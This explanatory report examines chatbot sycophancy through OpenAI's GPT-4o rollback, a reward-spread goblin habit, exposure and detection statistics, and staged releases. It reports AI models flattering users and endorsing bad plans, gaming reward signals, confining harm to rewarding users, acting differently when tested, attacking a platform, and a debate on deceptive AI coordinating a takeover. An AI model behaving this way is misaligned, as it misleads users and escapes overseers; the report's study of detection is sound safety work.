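- **Tuesday 29 April.** The release notes announced that OpenAI had reversed the update because of overly agreeable responses.

The new instructions took effect without retraining, so they were the fastest remedy available, though only a partial one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but influence a model's replies less than further training does.

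OpenAI could act this quickly because the behaviour was conspicuous and the previous version was ready to use. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, when automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. But a mistake that is quick to fix can still last for weeks. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one of its settings. OpenAI only had to restore the old setting, but the mistake lasted 25 days.

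### How a habit spread from one personality

OpenAI took months to remove a stranger habit, in which its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. User ratings didn't cause it, so it isn't an example of approval pressure, but it is useful here because the company could count the words and track them across settings and versions.

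OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

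In GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI broke down the mentions by personality. "Nerdy", a playful style that users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Those figures imply that the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response in all other styles combined.

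The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the rewards for responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins over those that didn't. Its designers had meant to reward a playful style but had unknowingly rewarded particular words.

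A third of all goblin mentions still needed explaining, because they appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI counted the words at successive points in training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Training applied the reward only when the instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If the word had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, for instance, it would also have roughly tripled elsewhere, perhaps from 0.01% to 0.03%. For words this rare, tripling the frequency is almost the same as tripling the odds, so nearly all of the multiplication in the odds formula carried over to responses where the reward was not applied.

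Later training could reinforce the habit, because developers sometimes reuse a model's own responses as training examples. Some of the responses that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and a model trained on them became more likely to mention goblins too. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

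OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

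Restoring an old version would not have solved this problem, because the habit was also in the data for the next version. Sycophancy could persist in the same way if a developer used a flattering model's replies as examples for its successor. It could also spread from a cheerful personality for hobby writers, where encouragement is harmless, to medical or financial advice.

Flattery may not spread as the goblins did, because a favourite word can fit into almost any answer, whereas flattery depends on what the user wants to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that models trained on simulated users could learn to confine harmful behaviour to the users who rewarded it. A rewarded habit may therefore spread widely or appear only in a few conversations, where few people see it, and a developer can't tell which will happen from the design of the reward alone.

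### Exposure

To compare habits that last for days with habits that last for years, an assessor needs a measure that includes both reach and duration:

exposure = number of users × time in service

A user-week is one person using the system for one week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The update took about a day to reach everyone, stayed in full service for three days, and took another day to withdraw. Counting the first and last days as half each gives four full days, or roughly 290 million user-weeks. The true figure is lower, since not everyone who used ChatGPT used GPT-4o, and the new instructions probably weakened the habit from Sunday night.

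Exposure measures how many people could have encountered the habit, not how much it harmed them. The number of additional bad answers can be estimated by multiplying exposure by the share of users who bring a risky request each week, then by the increase in the model's failure rate. If one user in 1,000 asked about a plan as bad as the restaurant plan each week, and the update raised endorsements of such plans from 20% to 65%, the updated model would have endorsed about 130,000 more of these plans than the old version. The request rate and the endorsement rates are invented, and an assessor would need to measure the real ones.

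The table compares the two cases with GPT-4o after the rollback and with an imaginary profession that also serves 500 million people a week. A pleasing habit starts in 5% of the practitioners and spreads according to the logistic model with *s* = 0.1. The profession's figure includes only the exposure that the spread adds.

| Case | Equivalent time with everyone exposed | Weekly users | Exposure in user-weeks |
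|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days | 500 million | 0.29 billion |
| GPT-4o after the rollback, until GPT-5 became the default | 100 days | 500 million | 7.1 billion |
| Creature words, from GPT-5.1 to late April 2026 | about 24 weeks | 900 million | about 21 billion |
| Habit spreading through a profession for ten years | 118 days | 500 million | 8.5 billion |

The profession takes about two years to add as much exposure as the GPT-4o update did in its few days of service. But nobody withdraws the profession's habit, and after ten years it has added about 30 times as much exposure as the update. A model's fast release is therefore less dangerous than it first appears if the developer withdraws the version within days. A bad version that stays in service for four months adds as much exposure as a decade of the profession's drift.

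The creature words have the largest exposure in the table but probably did the least harm, since a stray mention of a goblin hardly affects the reader. A mild habit that affects people's decisions could do more harm in total than a conspicuous one, because it may remain in use longer. GPT-4o after the rollback had 25 times the exposure of the withdrawn update. If the update had endorsed 25 more bad plans in every 100 than an honest adviser would, the restored version could have done as much total harm by endorsing one more in every 100.

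OpenAI's measurements suggest that the restored model still had a sycophancy problem. On a test where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 in August 2025 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common in GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so the fixed test may somewhat overstate its improvement, and the figures from real conversations are more informative. Neither result measures how often the models gave harmful advice, but they show that going back to an earlier version removed the increase in sycophancy and not the sycophancy that was already there.

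### Why GPT-4o was hard to withdraw

The April rollback returned users to a version they had been using a few days earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On Thursday 7 August, the company launched GPT-5 as the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

The protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

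Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company changed course within 24 hours, while Platformer dates Altman's promise to bring the model back to Sunday 10 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the model returned after an announcement on the Tuesday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* says that by then everyone who paid for ChatGPT could use it, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

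Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Many protesters objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights.

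The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to protest in public, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. The study also can't show that sycophancy caused the attachment. Some people missed GPT-4o's creativity, or a way of working they had spent months developing around it. For them, the new model may simply have been a worse tool.

The removal worked for most people. Free users didn't get GPT-4o back, so they moved to a less sycophantic default as fast as OpenAI could release GPT-5. OpenAI reversed the removal only for paying customers, who could hurt the company more by leaving. Wu reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model midway, whichever model the user had selected, so even paying customers couldn't always stay on GPT-4o.

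The protests also affected GPT-5. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a notice in which the company said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal. The notice said that users would see small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. The change wasn't necessarily a step backwards, because warmth can be good service. But the same users whose approval had helped shape the old model were now shaping its replacement, and a developer that responds to them can reintroduce a habit it has just removed.

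OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, 190 days after first removing it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more of the personality and creative help that people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates how much people wanted the model, because free users couldn't choose it. If the share applies to the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late February, it represents 900,000 people.

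Businesses have kept access for much longer. Many build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027, 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT. Both versions date from 2024, so neither is the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though its schedule shows three months for these two, and it can move faster when safety requires. People who use a chatbot that another company built on an OpenAI model may therefore keep encountering a habit long after it has disappeared from ChatGPT.

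Some users still haven't accepted the retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report from October, describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that people could run the model themselves. OpenAI could then never withdraw it from anyone who had downloaded it. Users have become attached to other models too. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans complained that its replacement was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

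*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A habit that wins approval would then help keep the model in service. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since people also defend products that serve them well. Still, an assessor has reason to ask how long a version has been in service and who relies on it before assuming that the developer can withdraw it in a day.

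Even the slow withdrawal of GPT-4o was quick compared with change across a profession. OpenAI took about six months to remove the model from ChatGPT altogether, while US doctors took at least nine years to halve their rate of opioid prescribing. OpenAI was faster because it could decide alone, once it was willing to disappoint the people who objected.

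## Finding the habit: what uniformity makes easier and what it makes harder

A developer may be able to remove a habit in a day, but only after somebody has found it. Finding a habit in a single model version mostly requires asking the right questions, while finding one across a profession mostly requires collecting enough records.

### How much 10,000 cases reveal

Suppose a researcher reviews 10,000 visits for colds, 100 from each of 100 doctors, to estimate how often doctors prescribe antibiotics that won't help. One doctor's visits tend to resemble one another, so each extra visit adds less information than a visit to a doctor who isn't yet in the sample. The standard correction is:

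effective sample size = cases ÷ [1 + (cases per doctor − 1) × intraclass correlation]

With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 10,000 visits carry as much information as about 917 independent ones. If the true rate is near 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points. Reviewing more visits to the same doctors barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000. To match 10,000 independent visits at 100 visits per doctor, the researcher would need 1,090 doctors and 109,000 visits.

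A tester who sends 10,000 different bad plans to one model version doesn't have to sample practitioners. If the version endorses about half of the plans, the estimated endorsement rate will typically be off by half a percentage point, and by less if the rate is far from 50%. The result also applies to every copy that receives the same kind of input, while an average for 100 doctors is a poor guide to any particular doctor.

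Much of this advantage disappears if the tester sends the same few plans repeatedly. In the earlier example, the model endorses half of all bad plans 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, so the intraclass correlation between answers to the same plan is 0.81. If the tester sends 100 plans 100 times each, the 10,000 answers provide only about as much information as 123 independent ones, far fewer than the doctors' visits. A large sample can also leave out the people most at risk. Ten thousand tidy plans written by another AI model would give a precise estimate for messages that few users send.

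### Tests that outsiders can run

Anyone with access to a model can test it without the developer's help. Working alone, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses for *The Granularity Gap* from eight variants of Google's Gemini models from three generations. Keough sent each variant 350 messages that invited flattery or agreement, and had another model score the responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. When the models had no special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. Across all conditions, the best generation 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as the best generation 2.0 model.

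Keough could also change one thing at a time. A direct instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average score across all the variants from 2.21 to 1.16. Nobody could give an entire profession the same instruction and then withdraw it.

The study has weaknesses that a larger team might have avoided. The judge was one of the Gemini models being tested, though it gave its own responses the lowest average score of the eight. A DeepSeek model that scored 582 of the responses was more lenient overall, which suggests that the Gemini judge wasn't going easy on Gemini models. Five people checked a small sample, but they included Keough and three family members. The change between generations is therefore more believable than the exact scores.

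Keough also found that a common kind of safety test, which checks whether a model refuses a request, can miss flattery. Refusal explained only 29% of the variation in responses' sycophancy scores. Demands for praise drew the most sycophantic responses, and a message such as "tell me I'm brilliant" contains nothing harmful for a model to refuse.

Testing has also become quicker. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into a test. AI agents work out what would count as an example, invent situations that might provoke it, play the user and score the conversations. The team took a few days to build tests for four behaviours, including sycophancy towards people with delusions, and ran each test on 16 models. A companion tool, Petri, explores a model more freely and may find behaviour that nobody asked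 about, which partly answers the objection that a tester has to think of the restaurant plan first.

Whether a test finds a habit can depend on who plays the user. In one check, Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the model scored only about 1 point higher for pep than an ordinary model on a 10-point scale. With other models as the user, the gap was about 6 points. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the habit.

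Hedden and Raghavan point out another advantage of a single system. If every firm hires with the same algorithm, investigators can trace a discriminatory pattern to that algorithm. With many algorithms, the pattern may come from the way their rankings interact or from the order in which the firms hire. OpenAI had a similar advantage when it traced the goblins to one reward signal. Harm from bad advice is harder to trace because it happens outside the conversation. The developer has a record of the conversation about the restaurant, but probably not of the bankruptcy two years later.

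### What a comparison group shows

Researchers usually test whether a habit harms people by comparing those who encountered it with similar people who didn't. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) did this with Medicare patients who had visited a US emergency department between 2008 and 2011 and hadn't received opioids in the previous six months. Within each hospital, they compared patients of the doctors who prescribed opioids most often with patients of those who prescribed them least often.

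The high prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of their patients and the low prescribers to 7.3%. The two groups of patients, about 162,000 and 216,000 respectively, had similar diagnoses and other characteristics. Over the next 12 months, the odds of long-term opioid use (six months' supply or more) were 30% higher among the high prescribers' patients. Emergency patients seldom choose their doctor, so chance largely determined which group they were in. High prescribers may have differed in other ways too, such as how they arranged follow-up care, but the comparison is still good evidence of harm, and it didn't require an experiment or suspicion of a particular doctor.

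The method works only because the doctors differed. If an opioid prescription adds the same risk for everyone, then:

difference in harm = added risk × difference in prescribing rates

If a prescription raises the risk of long-term use by 2 percentage points, the 16.8-point gap in prescribing rates would produce a 0.34-point difference in long-term use between the groups. If the gap had been a tenth as large, the difference would have been 0.034 points, and Barnett and colleagues would have needed 100 times as many patients to detect it as clearly. If every doctor had prescribed at the same rate, comparing their patients could not have revealed the effect, however many patients there were.

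A researcher faces this last situation when everybody uses the same model version. The model may treat some users worse than others, but the two groups can't be compared fairly because they also differ in the messages and profiles that led to the treatment.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the general problem in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). When a cause of disease reaches everyone in a population, he argued, comparisons within that population won't reveal it. They will only show what makes some people more susceptible. For example, in a country where every adult smoked a pack a day, lung cancer would look like an inherited disease.

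The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. If researchers compared users who had lost their savings with users who hadn't, they might find that the first group was more impulsive or knew less about business. They could reasonably conclude that those people needed help with money, and never discover that the model had encouraged everyone in both groups.

### Substitutes for the colleague next door

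An earlier version of the model can stand in for the stricter colleague. If a tester sends both versions the same messages, a large change such as the one Keough found will show up clearly, but a slow drift is harder to see. With 10,000 tests of each version and endorsement rates near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference by 0.7 percentage points, so a rise of 1 point could easily be noise. After five such rises, the total is unmistakable if the tester still compares the newest version with the first.

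Comparing two versions of a model does not reveal a habit that both have. Gupta and colleagues found this when they tested Bloom on ten models they had instructed to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was told to promote itself, but the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much.

Comparing what happens to users before and after an update is less reliable than comparing answers, because users' circumstances also change over time. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a random group of users on the old version. Their experience shows what would have happened without the update, much as the low prescribers' patients did. Only the developer can arrange this, and the developer has to measure something better than the thumbs-up ratings that helped make the GPT-4o update look good.

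Even a measure of real harm can miss a habit that affects few people. In the earlier example, one user in 1,000 asked about a bad plan each week, and an update raised endorsements from 20% to 65%. Among a million users, that means 450 extra endorsements a week. If one in ten led to a serious loss, the update would add 45 losses. But if 1% of people suffer such a loss anyway, chance alone typically shifts the total by about 100. The developer could easily see the difference by reading the 1,000 conversations about bad plans, if it knew to read those.

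Comparing a model's answers with human answers to the same questions can reveal a habit that every model version shares. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison and found that models affirmed users far more often than people did. But people aren't a neutral standard. Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a good friend would be, and if every doctor on a panel gave in to requests for antibiotics, a model that did the same would look normal.

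Rival models sometimes differ sharply. In Bloom's test of delusional sycophancy, Anthropic found the behaviour in 88% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two rivals that behave alike are less informative because they may share the habit, just as the models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shared mistakes.

Researchers can also create a comparison group, as Cheng and colleagues did. People who discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" afterwards than those who discussed one with a non-sycophantic model. This is direct evidence that the habit changes people's judgement, but the researchers measured feelings and intentions straight after the chat, while Barnett and colleagues followed patients for a year.

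The experiments also give a reason not to rely on users to report the problem. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as about equally objective.

### Rare habits

A habit that appears in one conversation in 10,000 is easy to miss in testing, yet a version that handles 100 million conversations a week will show it 10,000 times a week. If *p* is the habit's rate, the chance that *n* independent tests include at least one case is:

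chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 habit even once. Gupta and colleagues used 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, which would give a 3% chance. If *n* tests turn up no cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

Finding the habit takes far fewer tests when the tester knows which users it affects. If it appears only with the 1% of users who have a certain kind of profile, its rate among them is one in 100, and about 300 tests with that profile are enough, compared with the 30,000 tests still needed by a tester who doesn't know which profile matters.

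Whether a rare habit is found sooner in a profession than in a single model depends on how the cases are spread among practitioners. If every doctor shows the habit with one patient in 10,000, a doctor who sees 100 patients a week will show it about once every two years, and no colleague will see a pattern. If instead one doctor in 100 shows it with one patient in 100, the overall rate is the same, but that doctor shows it about once a week. A review of individual records could find that doctor even if no one already suspected the habit.

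The tester also has to recognise the rare case. People can't read 30,000 conversations for every release, so another model usually judges them. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, checked its automated judge of sycophancy against human labels on 50 responses. The published rates imply that the judge caught 25 of the 31 bad responses and wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones.

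If 30,000 tests included three real cases, a judge with those error rates would catch two or three of the real cases and wrongly flag about 7,900 acceptable responses. The 50 responses may well have included more borderline cases than ordinary conversations do, but even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable responses would produce about 300 false alarms.

### Judges with the same blind spot

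A tester can reduce random errors by using several judges, but this won't remove errors that all the judges share. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with a formula that allows for how much two models would agree just by being accurate:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

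The score is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and it rises towards 1 as they agree more. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

Nine models then marked other models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Goel and colleagues measured the accuracy of the 39 models in the study using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models could have earned higher marks by being more accurate, but the correlations for the nine judges still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the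 time and a Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. A stronger judge may therefore miss more of a strong model's mistakes. These correlations come from questions with right answers, and the study didn't test whether judges overlook flattery. Some of the similarity could also arise because certain questions are hard for every model, though the study found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Still, if two companies have trained their models on similar ratings, a judge from one may well rate the other's flattery as warm and helpful.

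Some researchers combine judges from different companies. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text, used judges from three model families. The third judge was used to break ties when the first two disagreed, which happened in 23.2% of single exchanges and 19.8% of longer conversations.

Voting helps only with errors that the judges make separately. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of flattering replies. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%. Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are replies that all three miss. The majority vote then misses about 13%, and adding judges with the same blind spot can't bring that below 10%. The judges agree on every reply in the blind spot, so high agreement doesn't show that they are right.

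Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible case of this. The study compared how 25 models described themselves with how AI judges and 151 people rated their behaviour. On responsiveness, a trait that includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The judges and the models may share an idea of what makes a good assistant that people don't hold. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because 25 models are too few to settle it.

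Asking a model whether it flatters people is no substitute for testing it. Across the five traits Contreras studied, the average correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was only 0.09.

Human checks are most useful when they include replies that the judges passed. Someone who reads only the flagged replies will find the false alarms but none of the misses. If people read 300 randomly chosen passed replies and find no flattery, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all passed replies contain any.

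Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make test conversations more realistic.

### Whether similar systems give fewer warnings

In 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated whether people would get an early warning if advanced AI systems were all alike. They were mainly concerned with deceptive systems, which would hide goals that their developers didn't intend. Hubinger used "warning" to mean a case where a system already in use caused obvious harm, and he thought one unlikely.

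Hubinger gave economic reasons for expecting advanced systems to be alike. Training a system would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be very expensive. The systems would then probably be either all safe or all unsafe.

A deceptive system might act too early, and get caught, if it expected a system with different goals to act first or to replace it. If its rivals and successors had the same goals, it would have less reason to hurry. They could all wait until they were strong enough to act together, and by then it might be too late to stop them.

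Shah doubted that the systems would be so alike, because developers would train them further for different tasks. He also thought that similarity would remove only the warnings that come from one AI system exposing another. A system could still attempt a deception beyond its abilities, and people could still demonstrate the problem themselves. Humans deceive one another in small ways without waiting until they can take over the world, and Shah saw no reason to expect AI systems to wait either. He thought warnings would probably be absent only if AI abilities jumped suddenly.

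Another participant replied with the example of a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, even if their strength grows gradually. Shah accepted that the first real attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he still expected smaller warnings. Assuming no sudden jump in abilities and no solution to the problem in the meantime, he put the chance of a minor incident with some real damage at 95%, of a major one at 60%, and of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%. Unlike Hubinger, Shah also counted problems that researchers found in the laboratory.

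Within three days, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update, which fits Shah's view that warnings come early. But evidence about flattery can't settle what a deceptive system would do, because flattery involves no hidden plan. It appears whenever a user sends the right kind of message, so there is no reason to expect early cases to be missing.

But people noticed that update largely because the version before it had flattered them less, and the milder sycophancy in the restored version lasted for months. Similar systems can therefore produce fewer warning signs even when none of them is hiding anything, as long as the harm is mild in each conversation and present in nearly all of them. This supports part of Hubinger's conclusion, but for a different reason.

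### Which system reveals a habit sooner

How soon people notice a habit depends on how suddenly it appears, how common it is and whether they can recognise it in a single reply. A habit of endorsing bad plans calmly and with good arguments counts as hidden, because each reply looks like good advice. The judgements below assume that practitioners differ and keep usable records, and that testers can still question older versions of the model. If a shared incentive affects all practitioners equally, the profession loses much of its advantage in finding the habit.

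| Habit | Where it probably comes to light sooner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, common, visible | The model | Millions of users see the change within days |
| Sudden, common, hidden | The model if testers ask the right questions, otherwise the profession | Two versions answer the same message differently, but few users notice |
| Sudden, rare, visible | The model | Even one case in 10,000 gives users many examples to share |
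| Sudden, rare, hidden | The profession, if a few practitioners account for most cases | Their records stand out, while untargeted tests of the model need tens of thousands of conversations |
| Gradual, common, visible | The model | Testers can put the same questions to the first version and the newest |
| Gradual, common, hidden | The profession | Practitioners without the habit provide a comparison group |
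| Gradual, rare, visible | The model | The developer can count cases across versions, as OpenAI did with goblins |
| Gradual, rare, hidden | Neither, unless the cases cluster among a few practitioners or one kind of user | Most reviews and tests will contain too few cases to show a pattern |

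## Limiting the damage by release method and by diversity

A developer can't find every habit in a new version before people use it. It can release the version slowly, so that few people encounter a bad habit before someone notices. It can also offer a variety of models, so that one bad policy doesn't reach everybody. But a slow release also delays improvements, and every additional model needs its own tests.

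### What a staged release saves

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only after checks. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million daily users and its new version flatters them. If 1% of users get the version for seven days before the developer withdraws it, the exposure (users multiplied by days) is 35 million user-days. If everyone gets it for three days, the exposure is 1.5 billion user-days, about 43 times as much.

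The saving depends on *d*, the chance that the checks catch the habit during the trial. If they miss it, the version goes to everyone, and here the developer still withdraws it three days later:

expected exposure = 35 million + (1 − *d*) × 1.5 billion

With *d* at 0.9, the expected exposure is 185 million user-days. With *d* at 0.5 it is 785 million, and with *d* at 0 it is slightly more than with no trial. The trial reduces exposure as long as *d* is above about 0.023.

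A staged release also delays good updates, and most updates are probably improvements. Holding back a good version for a week deprives 495 million people of about 3.5 billion user-days of better service. Suppose one update in ten has a serious habit and the trial always catches it. If the habit would otherwise have lasted three days, the trial is worthwhile only if a day with the bad version does at least 21 times as much harm as a day with a good update does good. If the habit would have lasted 100 days, the ratio falls to about 0.6. Trials are therefore most valuable against habits that people are slow to notice, but a week-long trial may also miss them.

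A smaller trial can reduce the exposure further. If one user in 1,000 asks about a bad business plan each week, a release to 0.1% of users produces about 500 such requests in seven days, with a total exposure of 3.5 million user-days. If someone is scoring the advice, 500 requests are enough to reveal a rise in endorsements from 20% to 65%.

### Why watching approval defeats the trial

If the developer compares the versions by thumbs-up ratings instead, users might approve of 80% of the old version's rated replies and 81% of the flattering version's. With 50,000 ratings for each version, chance typically shifts the difference by only a quarter of a percentage point. The flattering version will therefore almost certainly win, and a larger trial would make this wrong decision even more certain.

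If ratings favor flattery, a trial no longer limits the damage and may do harm. A developer choosing between an honest candidate model and a flattering one would do better to choose at random than to pick the one with the higher ratings. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update had this weakness.

The developer needs a measure that is quick to collect but doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. Waiting for real harm would take too long, because a restaurant that opens on bad advice won't fail within a week. The developer could instead have people with relevant expertise read a random sample of the advice, without telling them which version of the model wrote it.

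### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers who felt the April update was slightly off could have stopped it.

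OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases it planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch. Volunteers can describe in detail what bothers them, but they aren't a random sample, so if they like the new version more than other users like the old one, the difference may be due to who volunteered.

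Later documents show OpenAI testing updates that it might once have treated as minor. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a developer's public report on a model's safety), OpenAI compared ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with the version that replaced it on 3 October. The comparison included a new test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a separate safety report and ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use. An assessor should check which reasoning settings were used in any report's tests, since a model may give different advice when it reasons for longer.

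OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes some of the strictest checks now in use, alignment tests that could stop even OpenAI's own staff from using a model. A period of restricted deployment follows the tests. OpenAI introduced these safeguards because of the model's hacking abilities and an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safeguards show that a developer can stage a release even within its own company, but they are not mainly meant to catch flattery.

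OpenAI also simulated a release. It had GPT-6 Astra work through more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could test advice the same way, without exposing any users, by having a new version answer old conversations. This test is limited because the user's later messages were replies to the old version. If the new version had warned against the restaurant, the conversation would have gone differently.

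Simulated users avoid this problem because they can respond to whatever the model says. OpenAI uses them to test for emotional reliance over long conversations, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on this measure. But a calm, friendly endorsement of a bad business plan might not break any policy. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint that the mental-health and emotional measures for an earlier model checked only for policy violations. An assessor should therefore ask for a score for sycophancy itself, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

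User feedback can still help choose cases for these tests. OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks whether a new model repeats it, so the user's approval doesn't decide the score. This method would find less flattery than factual error, though, because people seldom report an answer that pleased them.

Published results can also change. OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims with free tools such as Anthropic's Bloom.

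### What regulators have asked for

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to act on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited reports linking chatbots to several deaths and hospital stays for psychosis. They warned that relying too heavily on users' thumbs-up ratings in training can make a model more sycophantic. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists signatories from across the country, but none from California or Texas.

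The letter contains 16 requests. Several concern how companies release and withdraw models:

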